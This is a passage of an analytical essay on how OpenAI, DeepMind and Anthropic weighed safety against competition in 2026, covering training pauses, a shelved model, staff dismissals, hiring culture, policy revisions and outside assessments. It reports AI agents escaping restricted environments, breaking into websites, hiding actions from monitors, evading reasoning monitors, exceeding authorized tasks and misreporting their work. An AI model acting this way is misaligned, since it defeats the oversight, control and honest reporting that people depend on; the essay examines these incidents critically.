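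OpenAI slowed its own work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and paused some of the work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model at that level could find unknown security flaws and attack well-defended systems without human help. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its caution to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

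Later that month OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff ended the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them break out of their restricted environments and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

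Outsiders could check only part of the work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company also says that it lost ground to competitors because of the pause. That is plausible, but the effect of 11 days without training is hard to measure.

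OpenAI made a clearer sacrifice when it cancelled a scheduled product. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's own researchers.

Internal tests found GPT-6.1 Astra more deceptive than its predecessor, and it sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. It did worse than the earlier model in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive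 Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Jain said the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, which is what customers want from a system that works with little supervision, but that this persistence also made it more likely to push past a limit. The safety tests therefore counted against something OpenAI could have sold. Exxon's climate scientists never had a comparable chance to hold up the company's main product, and no tobacco scientist stopped a cigarette from going on sale. The Astra decision is the strongest evidence in these cases that safety staff can stop a release.

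It falls short of proof, partly because the company had other reasons to be careful. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Another incident involving a model that its own tests had flagged would have been very damaging. An agent that misreports its work is also a poor product, so even managers with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held it back. Little is public about who made the final decision or whether anyone senior opposed it. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee can overrule them.

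The stop also turned out to be a delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), a few days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A delay can be what safety staff want, if the company uses it to fix the problem.

The published evidence on that is mixed. In OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the faults that had held up GPT-6.1, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they do not show whether GPT-6.2 improved on the shelved GPT-6.1.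 News reports did not identify the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 had done worse on, so outsiders could not easily tell whether GPT-6.2 had met the same standard.

OpenAI has since discussed when it would stop again. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the release, cites the training pauses and the decision on GPT-6.1 as part of how the company manages risk. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that certain models now in development might never reach the public. Neither company has committed to withholding them.

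Altman and Brockman have also proposed requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed levels of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open who would enforce the limits. They would base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal is more specific than the 2018 promise to stop competing, but it binds OpenAI only if other companies or governments adopt it.

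### Three dismissals and the outside assessors

While OpenAI was holding back a model on its researchers' advice, its security staff were investigating three other safety researchers, whom it later fired. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives both sides' accounts. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had been arguing inside the company against new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Today's leading models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of bad intent. A model that wrote out less of its reasoning might be more capable, but safety staff would lose that evidence.

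They had plenty of access. Balesni posted an outside researcher's proposal on the subject in a company channel whose members included Pachocki. He then helped write a similar proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak worked on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and complained that METR was not getting enough access. Then, on 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for the source.

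Investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, the author of the outside proposal. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and all three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

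Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. Model designs are valuable secrets, and a company may reasonably dismiss people who expose them. But a model's design also determines whether anyone can monitor it, so a rule that protects the secret also limits what staff can tell outside safety experts. Korbak says that colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a dismissal can frighten colleagues even when the employer has good reasons for it.

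OpenAI has also reorganised the people who do this work. The Financial Times reported that it had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. The company disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Independent assessors could reduce the need to trust either side. In September Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the promise. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a finding to be removed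 merely because it is unfavourable.

The restriction on publishing what employees tell the assessors matters more for insiders. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal. Employees can warn an outsider through an approved channel, but OpenAI keeps some control over whether the public hears the warning.

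### DeepMind's terms

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their mission by contract. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board to oversee it. Google never named the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would put their most powerful systems beyond Google's sole control. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, and in 2025 it dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. About 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, but they had no ethics board to send it to and no outside body that could hold Google to the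 terms of the sale.

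## Anthropic: recruiting people for their concern about AI

Anthropic's founders worked in the AI industry before starting the company. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led the project that produced GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic goes to unusual lengths to hire people who worry about AI, so if this kind of recruitment gives employees leverage anywhere, it should do so there.

### Why the founders left OpenAI

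In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said that after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group within OpenAI strongly believed that models would keep improving as developers added computing power, and that making them safe would require something besides scale. He has also said that he did not leave over technical disagreements. According to The Decoder, he no longer believed OpenAI's leaders were sincere. He led the GPT-3 project, but the company's top leaders made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases.

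Other accounts are less flattering. A Wall Street Journal article republished in To Vima accepts that safety mattered but also cites power, credit and lasting personal grievances. The Decoder, drawing on the reporter Keach Hagey, writes that Amodei tried to limit Greg Brockman's influence over the language models and felt left out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. These conflicts don't discredit the safety motive, since people who worry about how a company will use a technology have good reason to fight over who controls it.

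Amodei's departure from OpenAI is evidence that it is hard to change an AI company as an employee. He led OpenAI's most important project and had allies among its best researchers, and he still decided that he could not get his way. Almost everyone Anthropic hires has less power over Anthropic than he had over OpenAI. S. J. Green had similar standing at British American Tobacco, but he could not raise money and found a rival cigarette company with his colleagues. Amodei's strongest option was to leave, and doing so added another competitor to the field.

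### How Anthropic chooses its staff

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee picked for the task. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety choices that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions, not a full script. Candidates also have to describe a moral quandary they have faced. Failing this interview all but ends an application, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*.

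Two former employees told Mills that the question about shares was new, though posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest that some candidates heard it in 2025. Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer recruits are joining for the right reasons, and salaries of up to $850,000 before any shares give him reason to. The Decoder adds that some applicants spend an average of $4,600 on coaching, and that the anonymous coaches include current Anthropic employees, so candidates can pay the company's own staff to help them prepare for questions about their motives. One applicant wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

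The question tests whether a candidate would accept a loss if the company decided to stop. Employees' leverage depends instead on whether they would argue for stopping when managers wanted to continue. A recruit who trusted the leadership completely could easily pass. Anthropic also expects candidates to think critically about the company, which may screen out some of these people, but the company decides how much criticism is a good sign.

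Anthropic also encourages altruism after hiring. On its hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company offers to match employees' donations of shares one for one, up to 25 per cent of their grant. This is generous and complicates the usual suspicion about greed, but an employee who plans to give their shares away also has an altruistic reason to want the price to rise. Amodei, who has pledged to donate 80 per cent of his wealth, told an interviewer that he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

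Recruits seem to prefer Anthropic. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and Fortune (2025) put the ratio for DeepMind at almost 11 to 1. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80 per cent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta.

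These numbers don't show how much the mission attracts people. SignalFire expected some movement towards a fashionable young company, and DeepMind kept nearly as many of its people. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reports that 88 per cent of candidates accepted Anthropic's offers for technical jobs and 95 per cent for jobs in sales and marketing. If concern about AI were the main draw, researchers would presumably have accepted more readily than salespeople, although engineers also tend to have more offers to choose from. The retention figures cover people who joined before most of the company's growth, so they are weak evidence about the newer recruits who worry Amodei.

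### The race to the top

Amodei wants to use this popularity to change how other companies behave. He calls this strategy the *race to the top*, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains why he expects it to work. Other developers can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Its responsible practices also attract talented people, which pushes rivals to adopt similar practices.

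In Amodei's account, Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice, X, and a candidate with several offers joins partly because of it. He then asks the new recruit to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He claims that once a few people have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to coordinate it, and says that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press.

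If this works, a recruit puts pressure on a company by declining to join it, at no risk to their career. The company's managers don't need to care about safety to respond, only to want to hire the next candidate. Juul's staff warned their managers that the Altria deal would make hiring harder, but no competitor with a better policy was waiting to hire them away.

Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company, because it has more influence over the others, but he acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record, including the revenue and the lead it has given up at various points, justifies the strategy overall.

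### Has it happened?

Amodei names no practice, company or recruit when he describes the recruits' message, so outsiders cannot check his account. A company can also become "more interested" in a practice without adopting it.

The best-known case of copying is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic introduced it in 2023, and OpenAI and DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024), says Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced them. The timing is consistent with this, but the British government had also asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and no public evidence shows that candidates' messages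 were decisive. Anthropic has since removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, a change that rivals can also copy.

A more recent example is access for independent evaluators. Sam Altman matched Anthropic's promise of access within days, probably because of Anthropic's public example, without much help from recruits. OpenAI also had its own reasons after the Hugging Face attack. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

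Mowshowitz also has doubts about the recruiting message, although he calls it "a cool dynamic". Candidates have to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, so they have a reason to cite X whether or not it decided their choice. A rival may then overestimate how much X matters to engineers. He thinks the effects are usually good, and a company that adopts a sound practice because of a false impression has still adopted it. But a signal that candidates can fake may soon lose its value, particularly if rivals notice that the same people also cared about the share price.

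Mowshowitz's main objection is that the standard the others are racing towards, Anthropic's "top", is "still woefully inadequate" (thezvi). Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If the best current practices would not prevent a catastrophe, spreading them does not make up for everyone speeding up, and a company could spread them without being in the lead. The disagreement is therefore about whether Anthropic's methods would be good enough if every company adopted them. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out that he was wrong.

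Anthropic's success in recruiting could also weaken the pressure on its rivals to take safety seriously. If the researchers who care most about safety all go to Anthropic, rivals can replace them with people who are less concerned, and will hear fewer complaints from candidates. The pressure is strongest while worried researchers are willing to work for any of the companies, but Anthropic's hiring is meant to make them prefer Anthropic.

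### Experiments on hiring by social purpose

Research on ordinary jobs supports the first step of Amodei's account, that a good cause attracts workers. Vanessa Burbano (2016) hired people for short jobs through two online marketplaces and told some of them, chosen at random, about the employer's social responsibility. This group accepted lower pay than the others, and in one of the experiments the best performers gave up the most pay.

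Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List (2019) set up a company to hire people for data entry. They varied the wage they offered and whether they presented the work as socially useful. Presenting it that way raised the number of applicants by 25 per cent, which they estimated was about the effect of a 36 per cent wage increase. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work.

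These are good designs, since the workers were applying for real jobs and didn't know they were in an experiment. But the jobs were short and routine, and the workers weren't choosing between employers based on the dangers of their products. The results may well understate the effect for people who believe that the future of humanity is at stake. Attracting better workers also creates a problem peculiar to AI, because they help a company reach dangerous capabilities sooner unless it puts enough of them on safety.

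A social purpose can also make people behave worse. In a field experiment published in 2021, John List and Fatemeh Momeni employed more than 3,000 workers and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. About 20 per cent more workers shirked their main task when the employer introduced the charity. Variations of the experiment suggested that the cause was *moral licensing*, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to behave worse.

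These results are hard to apply directly to Anthropic, because the workers in List and Momeni's study cheated their employer, and the study did not test whether employees of a company with a good cause become more tolerant of harm to outsiders. People usually worry that staff at a safety-minded company will work too hard for it, and a former Anthropic employee has described something close to that.

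### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He quit about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* in November 2026. In the letter, Zarkesh (2026) says he believes that the founders were sincere, that the company selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he argues that these virtues can lead a company astray.

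An employee who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. This makes compromises on safety easier to justify, because falling behind would let a worse company take the lead. Zarkesh was disturbed that Anthropic required such a strong case before it would risk its position, and he thinks this explains the changes in its strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later it came to regard progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, as desirable. He also cites the weaker pause commitment and a reversal on how long the company keeps customers' data.

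The same reasoning gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its rivals. The company justifies pushing the frontier by saying that it cannot trust others to lead, so any sign that OpenAI takes safety seriously weakens its case. Zarkesh suspects that this incentive keeps Anthropic's opinion of Altman lower than it would otherwise be. That suspicion is at least consistent with Hagey's reporting, summarised by The Decoder, that Anthropic sees itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach.

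People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to think their work may be harmful, and their clever, kind colleagues tend to have the same biases. Zarkesh found it unsettling to think that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse. Although he already had doubts about the company, he did not see how much he had been rationalising until he left.

He now finds Anthropic's net effect on the world hard to justify. He blames it for speeding up the race by advancing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google, and for helping Chinese developers, who train their models on the answers of American ones. He also thinks its "dogmatic and hawkish" views of competitors and China have got in the way of cooperation.

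But he credits the company with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research, working with politicians and making more people aware of the risks. He calls its recent unilateral steps meaningful sacrifices, and lists the embedded evaluators, a delay to its next big pretraining run and the transfer of a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

These sacrifices are the best evidence against Zarkesh's own theory. A company that could justify any compromise to stay ahead would not have delayed a major training run. Zarkesh could reply that, as he wrote, the bar for such decisions is very high but can be cleared. His theory would then be less useful for predicting what Anthropic will do next. Distrust of OpenAI may also be correct, given the exit agreements it used until 2024 and Helen Toner's complaints about Altman. Zarkesh shows that people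 at Anthropic would be slow to notice if their view of rivals were wrong, but not that it is wrong. He also does not measure how much Anthropic accelerated the race, though Amodei himself accepts that leading companies do accelerate it.

Proposals to slow down may be a harder test. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its models, which Zarkesh calls a "true olive branch" because companies guard that information closely. He allows that a limit based on perplexity might suit OpenAI commercially and that the measure is only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic would have respectable reasons to reject such a limit, as it would with nearly any scheme, and Zarkesh doubts that even the company could separate those reasons from its competitive interests. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) also paraphrases him as writing that leading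 by example achieves less when the companies don't trust one another. If so, the distrust that justifies Anthropic's place at the frontier also weakens the race to the top.

Philip Morris used lawyers and a confidentiality agreement to keep Victor DeNoble quiet. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic's employees can talk themselves out of their objections without such pressure, because they sincerely believe in the reason for carrying on. This would be co-optation even if every manager were honest. Zarkesh is one witness, and he worked on making models more capable, so a safety researcher might have seen the company differently. Many employees who stay may have considered his argument and rejected it for good reasons.

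### Should worried people take the jobs?

The most influential advice on whether to work at AI companies has been a conditional yes. 80,000 Hours and Koehler revised it in 2024, after three surveys of people they considered experts and a year of events that had made them more worried about the companies. They summarised their view as "it's complicated" and favoured jobs that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, writing a company's safety policies and protecting models from theft. These jobs offer access to the best models, large amounts of computing power and the people who make the decisions. As a rule of thumb, they advised against work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards very powerful AI.

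They also rejected the common excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. A company makes an offer because it thinks the candidate is better than the next person on its list, so taking a harmful job probably increases the harm. High salaries suggest that talent is scarce, which makes each additional person matter more.

Their case for joining does not depend much on influencing a company's culture or decisions, which they thought could be a bonus but probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. Employees can act as part of a company's conscience, especially when it is small, but in many cases this won't change anything. They warned that colleagues might gradually persuade a newcomer to take the risks less seriously, and that high pay makes people stay longer than they think they should.

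Some people in the AI safety movement advise against ever taking these jobs. They argue that safety work at the companies mostly helps them keep building AI, because the same techniques make products easier to sell. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours and Koehler concede that RLHF probably accelerated the field, but guess that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

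The opponents also doubt the value of staying inside a company to raise the alarm. Companies will probably show the most sensitive information only to senior people, and an employee can expect to go public only once. There may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so an employee could keep waiting for better evidence. The opponents suggest working on policy or at independent research organisations instead. 80,000 Hours and Koehler recommend these alternatives too, which they say have grown a great deal.

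Another criticism is that when a respected organisation lists these companies' jobs as a way of doing good, it lends the companies some of its reputation, whatever the people who take the jobs achieve. Someone weighing up a single job offer will tend to overlook this. Defenders answer that a company full of people who don't worry about extinction would be more dangerous than one where some of the staff keep bringing it up. Both points can be true, and they apply to different jobs. A researcher with rare skills may change what a company does, while someone in IT support adds to its numbers and its image but has little chance of influencing its models.

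The most contentious part of the advice concerns jobs outside safety. 80,000 Hours and Koehler allowed that if one company were unusually responsible, helping it succeed would be very valuable, even through work unrelated to reducing risk. Zarkesh's argument begins from the same premise. Anyone who accepts it can justify almost any job at Anthropic, so it is crucial to judge the company correctly. Employees who own its shares and admire their colleagues are poorly placed to keep doing so.

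80,000 Hours and Koehler tell people to be ready to leave if they come to think the work is harmful. Fortune (2026) reports that former staff such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, have asked their former colleagues whether they still want to work on the technology. Employees would find that question easier to answer honestly if they had written down, before accepting the job, what would make them resign.

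## Anthropic: safety promises under competition, 2023–2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out the conditions under which it would stop training more powerful models. Anthropic went further than Juul or OpenAI, because its staff could compare its conduct with written rules. Juul's managers never named a share of non-smoking customers that would make them restrict sales, and OpenAI kept the right to decide when its promise to stop competing applied. Anthropic also made several other promises, and under competition it kept some of its commitments and rewrote others.

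### The pledge to pause

Anthropic modeled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the chatbots of 2023. Level 3 was for models that would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines or textbooks already do, or that showed some ability to act on their own. Each level had rules for protecting the model from theft and for releasing it. Staff had to test for dangerous abilities at set intervals during training. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training until they were.

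This pledge applied regardless of what other companies did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. No outsider could enforce the policy, and Anthropic's board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that could elect some of the directors.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. The company's tests could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, so it added filters to block dangerous answers. But days earlier it had narrowed the level 3 security rules so that they no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to the systems handling the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The change was perhaps sensible, since few companies could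 guarantee protection against their own engineers, but Anthropic made it just before the stricter version would have applied.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. Anthropic divided its rules into those it would follow alone and those it thought every developer should follow together, and moved the hardest requirements into the second group. It had promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. It now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

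Anthropic agreed to publish regular risk reports and a list of goals in place of the old pledge. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap groups these goals under security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Readers can judge the company by them, but missing a goal does not oblige it to stop.

Anthropic argued that its tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not made similar rules for everyone. It also said that a single company could not meet some of the later requirements alone, such as stopping the best-resourced states from stealing a model, and that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead.

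Roger Dearnaley put numbers on the argument against stopping alone in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If AI has about an 80 per cent chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it quickly and only 60 per cent when somebody else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone, even though a 20 per cent chance of disaster is terrible. His numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes everyone hurry, both percentages fall.

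The remaining promise is weak if Amodei's own description of the race is right. He wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay under version 3.0 would usually have to end within a few months, however dangerous the model. But a company that has promised to pause alone, and badly wants to avoid it, has a strong reason to interpret ambiguous tests in its own favour. A weaker rule that staff apply honestly could be better than a strict one they learn to work around.

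Some of the people who changed the policy had originally wanted rules of this kind. Holden Karnofsky, who promoted "if-then" commitments before he joined Anthropic, worked on version 3.0 and defended it in public. He was a safety-minded insider with influence, but this was not leverage in the usual sense, because the new version made it easier for the company to continue. An employee who had joined because of the 2023 pledge lost the best document they could cite in an argument.

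The new risk reports at least let outsiders criticise Anthropic's assessments of risk. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on whether AI could automate AI research, and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. Six months later METR found evidence of such a speed-up at Anthropic.

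### Two uses refused to the Pentagon

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Amodei met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wanted AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. Amodei refused to loosen a promise not to allow mass surveillance of people in the United States, or weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

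Amodei's refusal was narrower than some of his admirers assumed. He supported using Claude for foreign intelligence and did not object to partly autonomous weapons. He argued that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, which left room to agree to that use later. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and browsing, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

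The department replied that it had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should not decide how the military acts within the law. That argument would be strong in most fields, because elected governments are accountable for such decisions and companies are not. The argument is weaker where legislators have not yet considered what a new technology makes possible, because "any lawful use" then includes many uses that nobody has debated.

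Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to agree. If he refused, the department might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that a foreign adversary could use to sabotage American systems, or use a wartime production law to force the company to comply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI claimed to have secured similar limits, and amended the wording days later after criticism.

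Anthropic stood to lose the contract and, because of the designation, sales to companies that work for the military. Its finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The dispute also brought it admirers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Sales rose so fast for other reasons that the loss is hard to see in the accounts. A headline in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* puts first-half sales at $16 billion, more than three times its sales for all of 2025.

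In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they looked like retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided whether a supplier may set such limits. By late September relations had recovered enough for Anthropic to sign the White House accord on AI safety.

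Amodei made the decision and could have reversed it any day that week by signing. The public record contains little about whether his staff pressed him, though a chief executive who had recruited people for their principles would have expected some to leave if he gave way. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the same uses. Of all Anthropic's sacrifices, this is the easiest for an outsider to verify, because the other side expressed its anger publicly.

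### Customers' data

Under zero data retention, an AI company does not store a business customer's prompts or the model's answers after it has replied. Banks and law firms like this arrangement because the company cannot leak data it has not kept. The arrangement also makes misuse harder to detect, particularly when an attacker splits a harmful project into many requests that each look harmless.

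Anthropic decided to drop zero data retention and keep more data, partly sacrificing its customers' privacy, then reversed that decision. Zarkesh counts the original decision as a safety policy and the reversal as a concession to competition.

There is some evidence for the commercial pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi lists data retention problems with Fable, one of Anthropic's leading models, among the reasons the company struggled against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026. He adds that Anthropic discusses the problems in its prospectus. A customer who valued privacy could reasonably prefer the final outcome, so this case is less clear evidence than the RSP that the public lost something. But it does show that customers could influence the company without access to its deliberations, because they could buy from a competitor. The safety staff who would have used the stored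 data had no comparable threat to make.

### Development at twice the speed

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It published its conclusions on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares.

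METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

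METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It roughly estimated that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Researchers were mostly using the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them quickly and one person's speed does not translate directly into the company's.

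Outsiders could not have learned this from the products on sale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the calculation included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included newer models. Benchmarks may exaggerate real progress because they reward tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle that would halt progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that forecast.

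The result also bears on the revised RSP, in which Anthropic treats a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research as a danger threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and thought after reading the assessment that the company seemed to have crossed that threshold. This is her personal reading, but if it is correct, Anthropic had reached one of its most serious warning signs while preparing to sell shares.

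Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used it on most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been removed and which findings depended on it. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. That is a sound safety reason, since spreading methods for accelerating AI is dangerous. But these methods are also trade secrets, and outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest decided a particular deletion.

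Still, Anthropic invited the inquiry and let METR publish a conclusion that many people found alarming. This took less courage than it would have if investors had minded, because people about to buy shares welcome news that a company is developing its products twice as fast as a year earlier.

### The measures of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented proposals for a federal law and described several steps that Anthropic had taken on its own.

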